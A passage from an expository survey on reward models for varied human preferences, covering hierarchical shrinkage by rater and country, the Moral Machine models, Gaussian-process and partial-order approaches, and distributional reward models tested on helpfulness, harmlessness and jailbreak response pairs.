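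Bryan and Jenkins, in *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*, warn social scientists that surveys often cover thousands of people per country but fewer than 30 countries, and that the large samples of people don't make up for the small number of countries. Estimates of the variance between countries are then imprecise and tend to be too low, often substantially so in logistic models, which include the Bradley–Terry model. The rules of thumb they review range from 10 to 50 groups, and one sets a minimum of 30 for a good estimate of the variance. If the estimate of τ² is too low, countries look more alike than they are, and a developer would overstate how much of the reward the countries share.

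With so few groups, the prior strongly influences the result. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, illustrates this with a study of coaching for the SAT, an American school test, in eight schools. A flat prior on τ led to a wide range of plausible values, mostly below 20 points. A popular alternative, meant to be neutral, put most of its probability between 0.5 and 5 points, and the result largely reproduced that prior. When Gelman kept only three of the schools, even the flat prior failed because it allowed implausibly large values of τ. For fewer than about five groups, he recommends a mildly informative prior that makes extreme values unlikely without determining the result.

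A poor estimate of τ² has little effect on the estimates for the five countries, because each has hundreds of raters, so V is tiny and ω is close to 1 for any τ² in the interval above. It matters when a developer uses the model for a sixth country. With an average weight of 0.4 and an observed variance of 0.25, a 95% range for the new country's weight on warnings runs from about −1.1 to 1.9, which includes both strong dislike and strong liking of warnings.

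PRISM's raters were born in 75 countries, which is enough groups, but each country has only 20 raters on average. One compromise is to let only some parameters vary by country. *Modeling Transition Dynamics and Network Structure in Cross-National Process Data* (2026) does this in an analysis of how people in 14 countries worked through two test questions. It estimates some effects separately for each country and shrinks them towards a common distribution, but it uses the same baseline rates of moving from one action to the next for every country. A reward model could likewise let the weights on a few features, such as warnings, vary by country and keep the rest the same.

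### A slope and an offset for each rater

Datasets contain far more raters than countries, so developers can estimate the variance between raters much better. Arnav Raj's *PEBS*, a 2026 workshop paper, applies the shrinkage formula to individual raters in PRISM. Raj first trained one reward model, based on a language model with 7 billion parameters, on everyone's pooled preferences. He then left it unchanged and fitted a straight line for each rater that converts the shared reward into that rater's scores from 0 to 100:

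score = slope × shared reward + offset + noise

The slope is how many points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward, and the offset is how high the rater's scores are in general. The method has four steps:

1. Fit each rater's slope and offset to that rater's own scores by least squares.
2. Estimate τ² for the slopes, and separately for the offsets, by subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance.
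3. Calculate ω for each rater's slope and offset.
4. Shrink each slope and offset towards the population average accordingly.

Raj included only the 1,394 raters who had given at least six scores. The estimated τ² for the offsets was 115.7, so raters' general levels typically differ from the average by about 11 points. Individual scores vary by about another 23.5 points. For a rater with 6 scores, the formula keeps about 56% of the distance between the rater's own offset and the average. For a rater with 144 scores, the largest number in the data, it keeps 97%.

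To test the method, Raj repeatedly fitted the lines to four-fifths of each rater's scores and predicted the remaining fifth.

| Method | Typical error (points) | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward without calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone (complete pooling) | 25.52 | – |
| Separate line for each rater (no pooling) | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines, shrunk (partial pooling) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

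Giving each rater a separate line produced most of the improvement, reducing the error by 1.79 points. Shrinking the lines reduced it by another 0.40 points, and the shrunk lines did better than the unshrunk ones for 77.3% of raters.

Stricter tests gave smaller gains. Error fell by 7.55% when Raj fitted the lines to earlier scores and predicted later ones, and by 5.88% when he held out whole conversations. The 5.88% figure is probably the best guide to how the method would do in a new conversation, since scores from the same conversation tend to be related. On that test, P-GenRM, a rival method that matches users to typical profiles, reduced error by 8.13%. Raj also found that error fell by 9.66% on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful responses were, but by only 1.21% on a collection of conversations grouped by author.

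With no scores from a rater, the shrunk line is the same as the pooled one. With about three scores per rater it predicts worse than the pooled line, and from five onwards it predicts better, whereas unshrunk lines need 20 scores to match the pooled line. The dip at three probably occurs because three scores are too few to estimate V reliably for a line with two parameters. Raj attributes it to the trade-off between bias and variance, but with the correct values of τ² and V, shrinkage has a lower expected error than complete pooling at any sample size.

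Raj also derived a formula to forecast the gain from a small pilot study. In simplified form, the expected squared error in a rater's offset is τ² under complete pooling and (1 − ω)τ² after shrinkage, so the expected gain is ωτ². The forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the observed gain on four datasets, although in one of them every group was so large that shrinkage had almost no effect. On a fifth dataset, MultiPref, the forecast gain was 17.96% and the actual gain was 0.47%. MultiPref raters use a five-point scale, and Raj attributes the error to the assumption that differences are normally distributed. This limits what the results imply for other reward models, because most preference data consist of choices or coarse ratings, and few datasets use a 100-point slider as PRISM does.

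### Values or habits of scoring?

Most of the gain on PRISM seems to come from how people use the rating scale. Raj found that shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while shrinking the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets appeared even after he shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses. Learning whether a rater tends to give high or low scores doesn't require a reward model. A low offset might still reflect real dissatisfaction rather than strict scoring.

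Slopes are harder to interpret. A rater with a steep slope may care more about whatever the shared reward measures, or may just like using the ends of the slider. Raj argues that the variation in slopes on PRISM comes mainly from differences in values, because it is much larger than the noise in people's ratings. That comparison shows the differences are stable, but a habit of giving extreme scores is stable too. Comparing the same person's slopes across subjects would be more informative, because a scoring habit should appear on every subject, while someone's values might make them care more about response quality on some subjects than on others.

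A rater's slope and offset can't reverse the order of two responses as long as the slope is positive. Suppose the shared rewards are 1.5 and 0.5. A rater with a slope of 20 and an offset of 40 gets predicted scores of 70 and 50, and a rater with a slope of 5 and an offset of 60 gets 67.5 and 62.5, so both are predicted to prefer the first response. Held-out pairwise accuracy was therefore the same, 0.6834, with the pooled line and the shrunk ones. One rater had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, but this didn't affect the result. If the shared reward favours polite answers and a rater prefers blunt ones, no offset or positive slope will correct the prediction. Correcting it would take a personal component on the features themselves, as in the mixed-effects model.

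The lines can still improve how confident the predictions are. The average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out comparisons fell by 5.7%, though the loss on a typical comparison barely changed. Offsets cancel out of comparisons, so this improvement must come from the slopes.

Raj reports larger gains from using the calibrated rewards to relabel preference pairs and training new language models on the new labels. Accuracy on pairs from unseen raters rose by 8.81 percentage points for one model and 12.90 for another. These gains probably don't show the value of rater-specific lines. If calibration keeps responses in the same order for each rater, the new labels should match those the shared reward model would have given without it. The gain may come from replacing inconsistent human picks with a single model's picks.

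### Who loses from shrinkage

*James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* shows how partial pooling can worsen estimates for unusual cases, using the batting averages of 18 baseball players, based on the 1970 season. Shrinking the players' averages from their first 90 at-bats roughly halved the total squared error in predicting the rest of the season. But in 1,000 simulated repetitions, shrinkage gave worse estimates for the two best and two worst hitters. The shrunk estimate for the best hitter, Roberto Clemente, was too low every time.

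The same algebra that gives ω shows that shrinkage increases a group's expected squared error if the square of its true departure from the average is greater than 2τ² + V. With τ² at 0.25 and four comparisons, this happens only if the group's true weight is more than 1.22 from the average, which would apply to about one group in 70. With 100 comparisons, the threshold falls to 0.73, so shrinkage increases the expected error for about one group in seven, but the increases are much smaller. The table gives typical errors for groups with three different true weights on warnings.

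| Comparisons | No pooling, any group | Shrunk, true weight 0.4 | Shrunk, true weight 1.2 | Shrunk, true weight 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Squared error can understate the harm from shrinkage, because a reranker uses only which response has the higher reward, not the size of the difference. For example, a small group that dislikes warnings might have a true weight of −0.4 on them. After four comparisons, shrinkage reduces the typical error of the group's estimate from 1.00 without pooling to 0.67, but it also reduces the chance that the estimate is correctly negative from 66% to about 12%. When two responses differ only in their warnings, a reranker using the shrunk estimate would therefore usually choose the one this group likes less.

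Shrinkage is useful because the developer doesn't know which groups are unusual. For a group whose true weight is 0.4, the unpooled estimate has the right sign 66% of the time and the shrunk estimate 98% of the time, and groups near the average are much more common than groups at −0.4. Even for a group at −0.4, the unpooled estimate has the right sign only 66% of the time, which is not much better than chance. These figures assume that the developer has a good estimate of τ² and that the groups roughly follow a normal distribution. A small minority far from everyone else violates the second assumption, and its shrunk estimates will be less accurate than the formula implies.

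Raj raises this concern about PRISM, where the shrunk lines predicted scores worse than the single pooled line did for 28.1% of raters. He connects this to raters with genuinely extreme tendencies and recommends checking the effect on minority raters. But most of the 28.1% would have been better off with more shrinkage. A shrunk line lies between the pooled line and the rater's own, so if it predicts worse than the pooled line, the rater's own line will nearly always predict worse still. Shrinkage may instead have hurt the about 22.7% of raters whose unshrunk lines predicted better than their shrunk ones. Raj is right, however, that if raters from under-represented populations have given fewer scores, the formula will pull them further towards the majority than other equally unusual raters.

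The most direct remedy is to collect more data from small groups. With 100 comparisons, the shrunk estimate for the group that dislikes warnings has the right sign about 95% of the time, close to the 98% without pooling. Developers can also limit how far shrinkage moves an estimate. Capping the movement at one standard error cut the typical error for Clemente from 0.077 to 0.056, compared with 0.049 without shrinkage, and kept most of the benefit for the other players. Developers can also change the average towards which the model shrinks estimates. Clemente had led the league over the previous few years, so a well-informed fan would have compared him with other outstanding hitters. Similarly, a reward model could shrink estimates for a rater with few judgements towards the average for people with similar preferences instead of the average for everyone.

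## How do Bayesian models place individuals within groups?

A Bayesian hierarchical model shrinks each person's estimates towards a group average, which it learns at the same time from the group's members. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes such a model for the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Although the visitors judged crashes rather than AI responses, the model has the same parts as a mixed-effects reward model.

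### From a dilemma to a choice

In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing on a red signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, a child and two adults. The model predicts a respondent's choice in four steps:

1. It describes each outcome by who survives, using 24 counts. Twenty are for kinds of character, such as "old man" or "female doctor", and the rest are for circumstances such as crossing on red.
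2. It converts the 24 counts into 18 more abstract features. A female doctor, for example, adds one to "female" and one to "doctor".
3. It multiplies each feature by the respondent's weight for it and adds up the results. The total is the outcome's utility, which plays the role of a reward.
4. It puts the difference between the two utilities through the logistic function, as the Bradley–Terry model does with rewards, to get the probability that the respondent swerves.

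Suppose a respondent gives each survivor a weight of 1.0, with 0.5 extra for a child, 0.2 less for an elderly person and 0.1 less for someone crossing on red. Swerving saves the pedestrians and has a utility of 3 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 2.1. Staying on course saves the passengers and has a utility of 3.5. The difference is −1.4, so the respondent has a 20% probability of swerving. If the respondent added 0.2 for an elderly person instead of subtracting it, the probability would be 45%.

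### Weights around a group norm

Each respondent has 18 weights but made only 13 decisions in a typical session, so the model needs information from other people. It assumes that the weights of person i in group g come from a normal distribution:

w_i ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g)

Here w^g is the group norm, or the average weights in the group. In the earlier notation it equals β + b_g, and a person's difference from it is the personal component c_u. The diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ^g holds each feature's variance, which is large if the group's members disagree about that feature. The off-diagonal entries describe which weights tend to rise and fall together.

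These other entries let a judgement about one feature inform the estimate for another. Kim and colleagues give the example of infancy and pregnancy, which people probably value for related reasons. Suppose both weights have a variance of 1 within a group and a correlation of 0.8. If a respondent's weight on infants is 1 above the norm, the model's estimate of their weight on pregnant women is 0.8 above it, even if they have never seen a dilemma with a pregnant woman. The standard deviation around that estimate is 0.6, compared with 1 for a respondent with no data.

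The 18 features form 153 pairs, and the model has to estimate a correlation for each pair from the data. Kim and colleagues therefore used a prior that mildly favours weak correlations. The model estimates the group's norm, the covariance matrix and each person's weights together. It gives a high posterior probability to values that make the observed decisions likely without placing people implausibly far from their group's norm. For example, it estimated all three from 1,287 decisions by 99 Danish respondents.

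### What the test measured

To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 decisions of 10,000 randomly chosen respondents. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight decisions, and predicted the remaining five. They compared the model with three simpler benchmarks.

| Model | Whose weights | Weights apply to | Learns from other people |
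|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | One set for everyone | 24 characters and circumstances | Yes |
| Benchmark 2 | One set for everyone | 18 abstract features | Yes |
| Benchmark 3 | A separate set for each person | 18 abstract features | No |
| Hierarchical model | A separate set for each person, around a norm | 18 abstract features | Yes |

Benchmark 2 uses complete pooling, and benchmark 3 uses almost none. The gap between benchmarks 1 and 2 measures the gain from describing characters by abstract features. The hierarchical model's margin over benchmark 2 measures the gain from letting people differ, and its margin over benchmark 3 measures the gain from linking people to one another. This last margin combines the effects of the norm and the covariance matrix, because the hierarchical model learns both and benchmark 3 learns neither. Testing a version with a norm but no correlations would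 have shown how much each contributes.

The hierarchical model's accuracy rose steadily with sample size, while benchmark 3's stayed flat. Each person supplied eight decisions regardless of sample size, so the hierarchical model must have improved by drawing on other people's decisions. The two benchmarks with common weights also improved, because their single set of weights was estimated from more data.

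The test provides little evidence about what countries have in common, because Kim and colleagues treated each sample as a single group. The respondents came from across the site, so the norm was an average over whichever visitors the sample included. The model had no country norms to compare in this test, and it would have predicted just as well if the shared part reflected habits found only among the site's users.

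Kim and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with how long 1,727 US respondents took to decide. People tended to answer more slowly when the model predicted a near tie than when it gave a probability far from 50%. As described earlier, picks alone can't distinguish a strong preference from a consistent way of answering. Response times could help because they give separate information about how hard a choice was, although a developer would have to allow for people who are generally quick or slow.

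### Adding a level for countries

A third level would measure what countries share. People's weights vary around their country's norm, and the countries' norms vary around a human mean:

w_i ~ Normal(w^g, Σ)

w^g ~ Normal(w^0, T)

The human mean w^0 is the shared component β. The diagonal of T contains the between-group variance τ² for each feature, and the diagonal of Σ contains the variance among people in the same country. For simplicity, Σ is the same for every country, but it could vary.

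T and Σ need to be separate. In the Danish example, Kim and colleagues' prior for the group norm is centred on zero and uses the same covariance matrix as the differences among the group's members. This is harmless with one group and plenty of data. With many countries, it would mean assuming that countries differ from one another as much as people within a country do, which is one of the things the model is supposed to estimate.

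For each feature, a researcher would compare the human mean, the variance between countries and the variance within them. The table uses invented values and assumes countries of equal size.

| Feature | Human mean | Variance between countries | Variance within countries | Share of variance between countries | Countries with a positive norm | People with a positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
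| Saving more lives | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 10% | Over 99% | 94% |
| Saving people of higher status | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 20% | 75% | 62% |
| Staying on course | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1% | 84% | 54% |

Countries differ least on staying on course, but people within every country are almost evenly split on it. A small variance between countries therefore shows only that nationality explains little of the disagreement. People broadly agree only if the mean is also large compared with the total spread among people, as it is here for saving more lives.

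### What varies across countries in the Moral Machine data

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions that people in 233 countries and territories made on the same website. They measured nine preferences without fitting a three-level model. For each preference, they calculated how much more often respondents spared one kind of character than another, averaging over everything else in the dilemma. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones.

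Almost half a million respondents also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues split them into two groups by each characteristic, and no split reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, men and women both favoured sparing women, but women did so more strongly. These are averages over large groups, so many individuals could still hold the opposite preference.

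Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, whereas Community Alignment covers five. An algorithm that merges similar countries step by step produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern contains many Confucian and Islamic countries, and the Southern contains Latin America and some countries with French influence.

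The clusters differed in the strength of several preferences:

- The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The preference for sparing people of higher status followed the same pattern.
- The preference for sparing humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster than in the other two.
- The preferences for sparing women and physically fit people were especially strong in the Southern cluster.
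- Only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and the moderate preference for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three.

Two of the three strongest preferences overall, for humans and for the young, differed markedly between clusters, while the two that were similar across clusters were weak or moderate. In a hierarchical model, preferences that are both strong and variable would have a large shared weight and large group components, so a developer who looked only at the shared weights would miss the differences.

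The clusters don't give the variances that a three-level model needs. Before grouping the countries, Awad and colleagues rescaled the preferences so that each had the same spread across countries. A preference on which countries barely differ then counts as much as one on which they differ sharply. Cluster averages can also hide variation between countries. The preference for people crossing legally was similar across clusters, but stronger in countries that are richer and have a stronger rule of law.

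A three-level model could shrink the estimate for a country with few respondents towards the norm expected for its level of wealth or rule of law. This may help, since across 72 countries, cultural distance from the United States had a correlation of 0.49 with distance from it in Moral Machine preferences.

Some of the apparent differences in the strength of countries' preferences may be due to noise in the answers. Respondents who opened the written description of a dilemma showed stronger preferences than those who saw only the pictures, perhaps because they answered more consistently. The share who opened it may differ between countries.

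The respondents also chose to take part, and most were college-educated men in their 20s or 30s. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the US respondents to match the population, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small effect for passengers and pedestrians. This is some reassurance about averages within one country, but less about differences between countries. Young, educated internet users in different countries may be more alike than the countries' populations as a whole, in which case the site's data would understate the variance between countries.

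### A consensus function without a fixed formula

Kim and colleagues' model adds up features, and people don't always judge that way. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reports pooled models fitted to 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions about pedestrians. The additive model included a penalty for crossing illegally. In one case, the car was heading for a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally, while a cat was crossing legally. The model predicted that 41% of respondents would save the woman, but 78% did. Respondents seem to have treated the case as a choice between a human and an animal, and to have given much less weight to who was breaking the law.

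A neural network, which can learn such interactions, correctly predicted 77.4% of held-out decisions, compared with 76.3% for the additive model. Adding six features for the type of dilemma, such as human against animal, raised the additive model's accuracy to 77.1%. The network's accuracy is roughly the best that any model can achieve if it ignores who is answering. The other 23% or so of decisions reflect chance and differences between people, and personal or group components can predict only the differences.

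A missing interaction can distort those components too. The Moral Machine generated its dilemmas at random, so countries saw similar mixes. But PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, so a group that often raised a subject the formula fits poorly could appear to have unusual values.

Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, avoid a fixed formula by using Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It assumes only that items with similar features tend to have similar values, and the data determine the rest of the function's shape. In their model, the value of item a to user j is

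t(a) + v_1(a) × w_1(j) + … + v_C(a) × w_C(j)

The consensus function t is the same for every user. Each v is a pattern of taste, such as a ranking of science fiction novels, and w(j) is how far user j shares that taste. Suppose a novel has a consensus value of 0.5 and a value of 1.2 on the science fiction pattern. Its total value is 1.1 for a user with a weight of 0.5 on that pattern, and −0.1 for a user with a weight of −0.5. Priors pull both the patterns and the users' weights towards zero, so patterns that the data don't support end up with little effect, and the researcher only has to choose a large enough C.

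The model can include demographic details as features of the user, so that similar users are expected to have similar weights, but it has no group component and nobody has to belong to exactly one group. Simpson and Gurevych point out that separate clusters waste information when tastes only partly overlap, as when two readers like the same science fiction but disagree about other genres.

Estimating the consensus and personal tastes together helps when different people judge different items. If only science fiction fans have compared a novel with others, a simple average overstates how much most readers would like it. This model can attribute part of the novel's success to those fans' tastes. PRISM has an extreme version of this problem because only one rater judged the responses to each prompt.

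Unlike the mixed-effects model, this model doesn't require departures from the consensus to average to zero. If most users in the data like science fiction, the model could include that preference in t or give most users a positive weight on the science fiction pattern, and only the priors determine which it does.

Simpson and Gurevych tested the model on preferences for types of sushi and on judgements of which of two arguments is more convincing. The argument data had 1,442 users and about 16,400 training comparisons, or roughly 11 per user. The model improved on the previous best method for judging arguments. Modelling personal preferences and the consensus together improved predictions of both. The argument data had no user features, so the model could only predict the consensus for a new user.

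Gaussian processes are usually too slow for large datasets because they relate every item to every other item. Simpson and Gurevych summarise the items and users with a fixed number of representative points and update the model on small random batches of comparisons, so the computation needed for each update doesn't grow with the dataset.

### Shrinking rankings instead of rewards

All the models so far give each person a number for every item, which implies that any two items can be ranked or tied. The models in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) instead estimate a partial order for each group, which ranks some pairs of items and leaves others incomparable.

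Incomparable items are different from tied ones. Suppose people split evenly between responses A and C, and also between B and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, all three must have the same reward, so people should also split evenly between A and B. In a partial order, A can rank clearly above B while C is incomparable with both. This might happen if A is a better version of B and C is a different kind of answer.

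The model derives the partial orders from hidden scores. Each item has several scores, and it ranks above another item only if it is higher on all of them. With scores of (2, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 2) for C, A ranks above B, but C is not ordered relative to either. With one score per item, every pair has an order, and the model reduces to a hierarchical version of Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings.

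Li and colleagues link the groups by drawing each group's hidden scores around a central set of scores, which defines a central partial order. A coupling parameter between 0 and 1 sets how closely the groups' orders follow the central one. At 0 the groups' orders are independent, and at 1 they are identical to the central order. The model estimates the coupling from the data, much as other hierarchical models estimate between-group variance, except that a higher value means the groups differ less. A version for data without group labels also estimates which people belong to the same group.

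Li and colleagues tested this second version on two sets of human preferences. In one, 46 listeners each made 30 comparisons among 12 short sounds, and about 80% of them made choices that formed cycles. The model sorted the listeners into five clusters. It scored 1,594 on WAIC, a measure of expected predictive error where lower is better, against 2,047 for a mixture of three Plackett–Luce models. In several clusters, a large top group of sounds had no order among them, and a few other sounds were clearly worse.

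The other dataset, rankings of sweet potato varieties by 111 people in Ghana, gives partial orders less support. The model found three clusters unrelated to gender and predicted better than a single partial order for everyone (314 against 388). But under two alternative assumptions about how people make errors, it put everyone in one cluster. The estimated orders were also nearly complete rankings, so it is surprising, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, that the more complex model predicted better.

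These models describe preferences among a fixed set of items, which limits their use for training language models. RLHF needs a number for every response, including new ones, and a partial order doesn't provide one. Li and colleagues' model can include item features, but the weights on those features are the same for every group, so it would predict no group differences for a response that nobody had ranked. It also learns little from pairwise comparisons. In simulations with ten items, its recovery of the true orders, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.46 when people compared two items at a time and 0.81 when they ranked all ten.

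## What can be learned when raters' identities are not recorded?

Mixed-effects and Bayesian models require a record of which judgements came from the same person, which many preference datasets lack. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examined what a reward model learns without it. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following or the day of the week.

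### Pooled fitting ranks responses by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen response to the same prompt. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

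The proof uses the fact that, when the loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted total of wins against all its rivals equals its actual total. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher reward. The strength of a rater's preference for a response matters only if it changes how often they pick it.

In the example below, from the same paper, raters always pick the response they value more, and the Borda count treats a response compared with itself as half a win.

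| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Pooled reward, with C set to 0 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

Option A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. The pooled model still ranks B first, because 90% of raters prefer B to C and the model weights every win equally. A rater who wants A to come first could exploit this by claiming to prefer C to B.

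The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any reward. If a prompt has only two responses, the Borda count favours the one that most raters pick. Pooled fitting also ranks responses by average value if raters' departures from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. It misranks responses when people disagree much more about some than others, as they do about A here.

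A Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the data. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equal-sized groups. One group's rewards for three responses are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. It also has the highest Borda count if the third response makes up 2% of the alternatives in the data, but at 4% the first response has the highest count. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't correct the ranking.

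Such reversals can occur in real data but are not the norm. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%. In another test, they simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A pooled reward model put 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward.

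### A distribution of reward for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed and tested two versions of a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. The distribution is meant to show how much the reward varies with the hidden context, so it can stay wide even with unlimited data.

The mean-and-variance version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and assumes a normal distribution. The probability of a pick is

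P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. Suppose A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The formula gives A a 68% chance of being preferred.

The categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1. If p_A(i) is the probability that A has the i-th reward, then

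P(A preferred to B) = Σ_i Σ_j p_A(i) × p_B(j) × w_ij

where w_ij is 1 if the i-th reward is higher than the j-th, ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. This version can describe a response that some people love and others hate, because the distribution can have two peaks. Developers train both versions as they would a Bradley–Terry model.

The distributions also provide a measure of how much hidden context affects a whole dataset:

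r² = variance of the mean rewards / (variance of the mean rewards + average variance within responses)

The r² is the share of the variation in reward that the text of the responses accounts for, so a low r² means that hidden context accounts for much of the variation.

### The experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In half the comparisons, raters had picked the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. A model trained on both halves doesn't receive as an input which objective raters used, so the objective is hidden context.

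At first the model could infer the objective from the prompts, because most of those in the harmlessness half were attempts to get a harmful answer. So the researchers had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. GPT-3.5 was an imperfect substitute for human raters. When it judged by the original objective, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the raters.

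They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs for which the reward model preferred the harmful response. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of held-out helpfulness comparisons for which the reward model preferred the same response as the rater.

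| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single reward | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single reward | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by lowest 1% | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
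| Categorical, ranked by lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the lowest 1% means comparing the reward that each response has only a 1% chance of falling below. In the earlier numerical example, this reward is −1.3 for A and −0.2 for B, so a cautious system picks B even though A has the higher mean. A helpful but harmful answer tends to have a wide reward distribution because it scores high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness.

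The benefit came entirely from this cautious ranking. When responses were ranked by mean reward, both distributional models preferred harmful responses more often than the single-reward model did. The improvement from 25.1% to 13.4% is a difference of 22 pairs out of 187, and the mean-and-variance model's improvement is a difference of only nine. The researchers didn't train a language model on these rewards, so the results show which responses the reward models would reward but not how a chatbot trained with them would behave.

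The r² of the mean-and-variance model was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. The categorical model's r² was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively. Both models had their lowest r² on the combined data, which showed that mixing the objectives had added hidden context. But an r² of 0.53 came from the combined data in one model and from a single objective in the other, so an r² is informative only when compared with that of the same kind of model fitted to other data.

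### Later tests with several raters per pair

The researchers in the previous experiment created the disagreement themselves, whereas *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind Community Alignment) tested distributional models on disagreements between real raters. It used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of responses. By the paper's definition, raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

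Their own mean-and-variance model differs from the 2023 version in three ways. It learns from the full set of raters' labels for a pair, including ties and whether a preference was slight or significant. It is trained to match the proportions of those labels. It also allows the two rewards to be correlated, which changes the variance of the gap between them to

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ is the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 that the researchers tuned. They also trained a classifier to predict how raters' scores are spread over HelpSteer2's five-point scale.

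The table shows each model's held-out accuracy and how well it detected contested pairs, those on which raters clearly disagreed. The detection score is the probability that the model rates a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
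| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| 2023 mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| 2025 mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-point classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The 2023 model detected disagreement a little better than chance but was much worse at predicting which response people preferred. The 2025 version avoided that loss of accuracy, but on HelpSteer2 it detected disagreement hardly any better than the 2023 version. Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed the labels, the loss and the correlation together, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. Even a model with the best score, 0.648, would miss many contested pairs.

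Another approach replaces the missing raters with simulated ones. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (*Beyond the Binary*, 2024) had a language model judge each training pair ten times, then trained the reward model to score the two responses further apart when the ten votes agreed. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and human preferences rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several good answers and stayed at about 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer. The test had only 150 pairs, and the human preferences were three annotators' estimates of how ten people would vote. The simulated votes can suggest which pairs are contested, but they contain no new information about the actual raters.

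### Opposed groups can look like indifference

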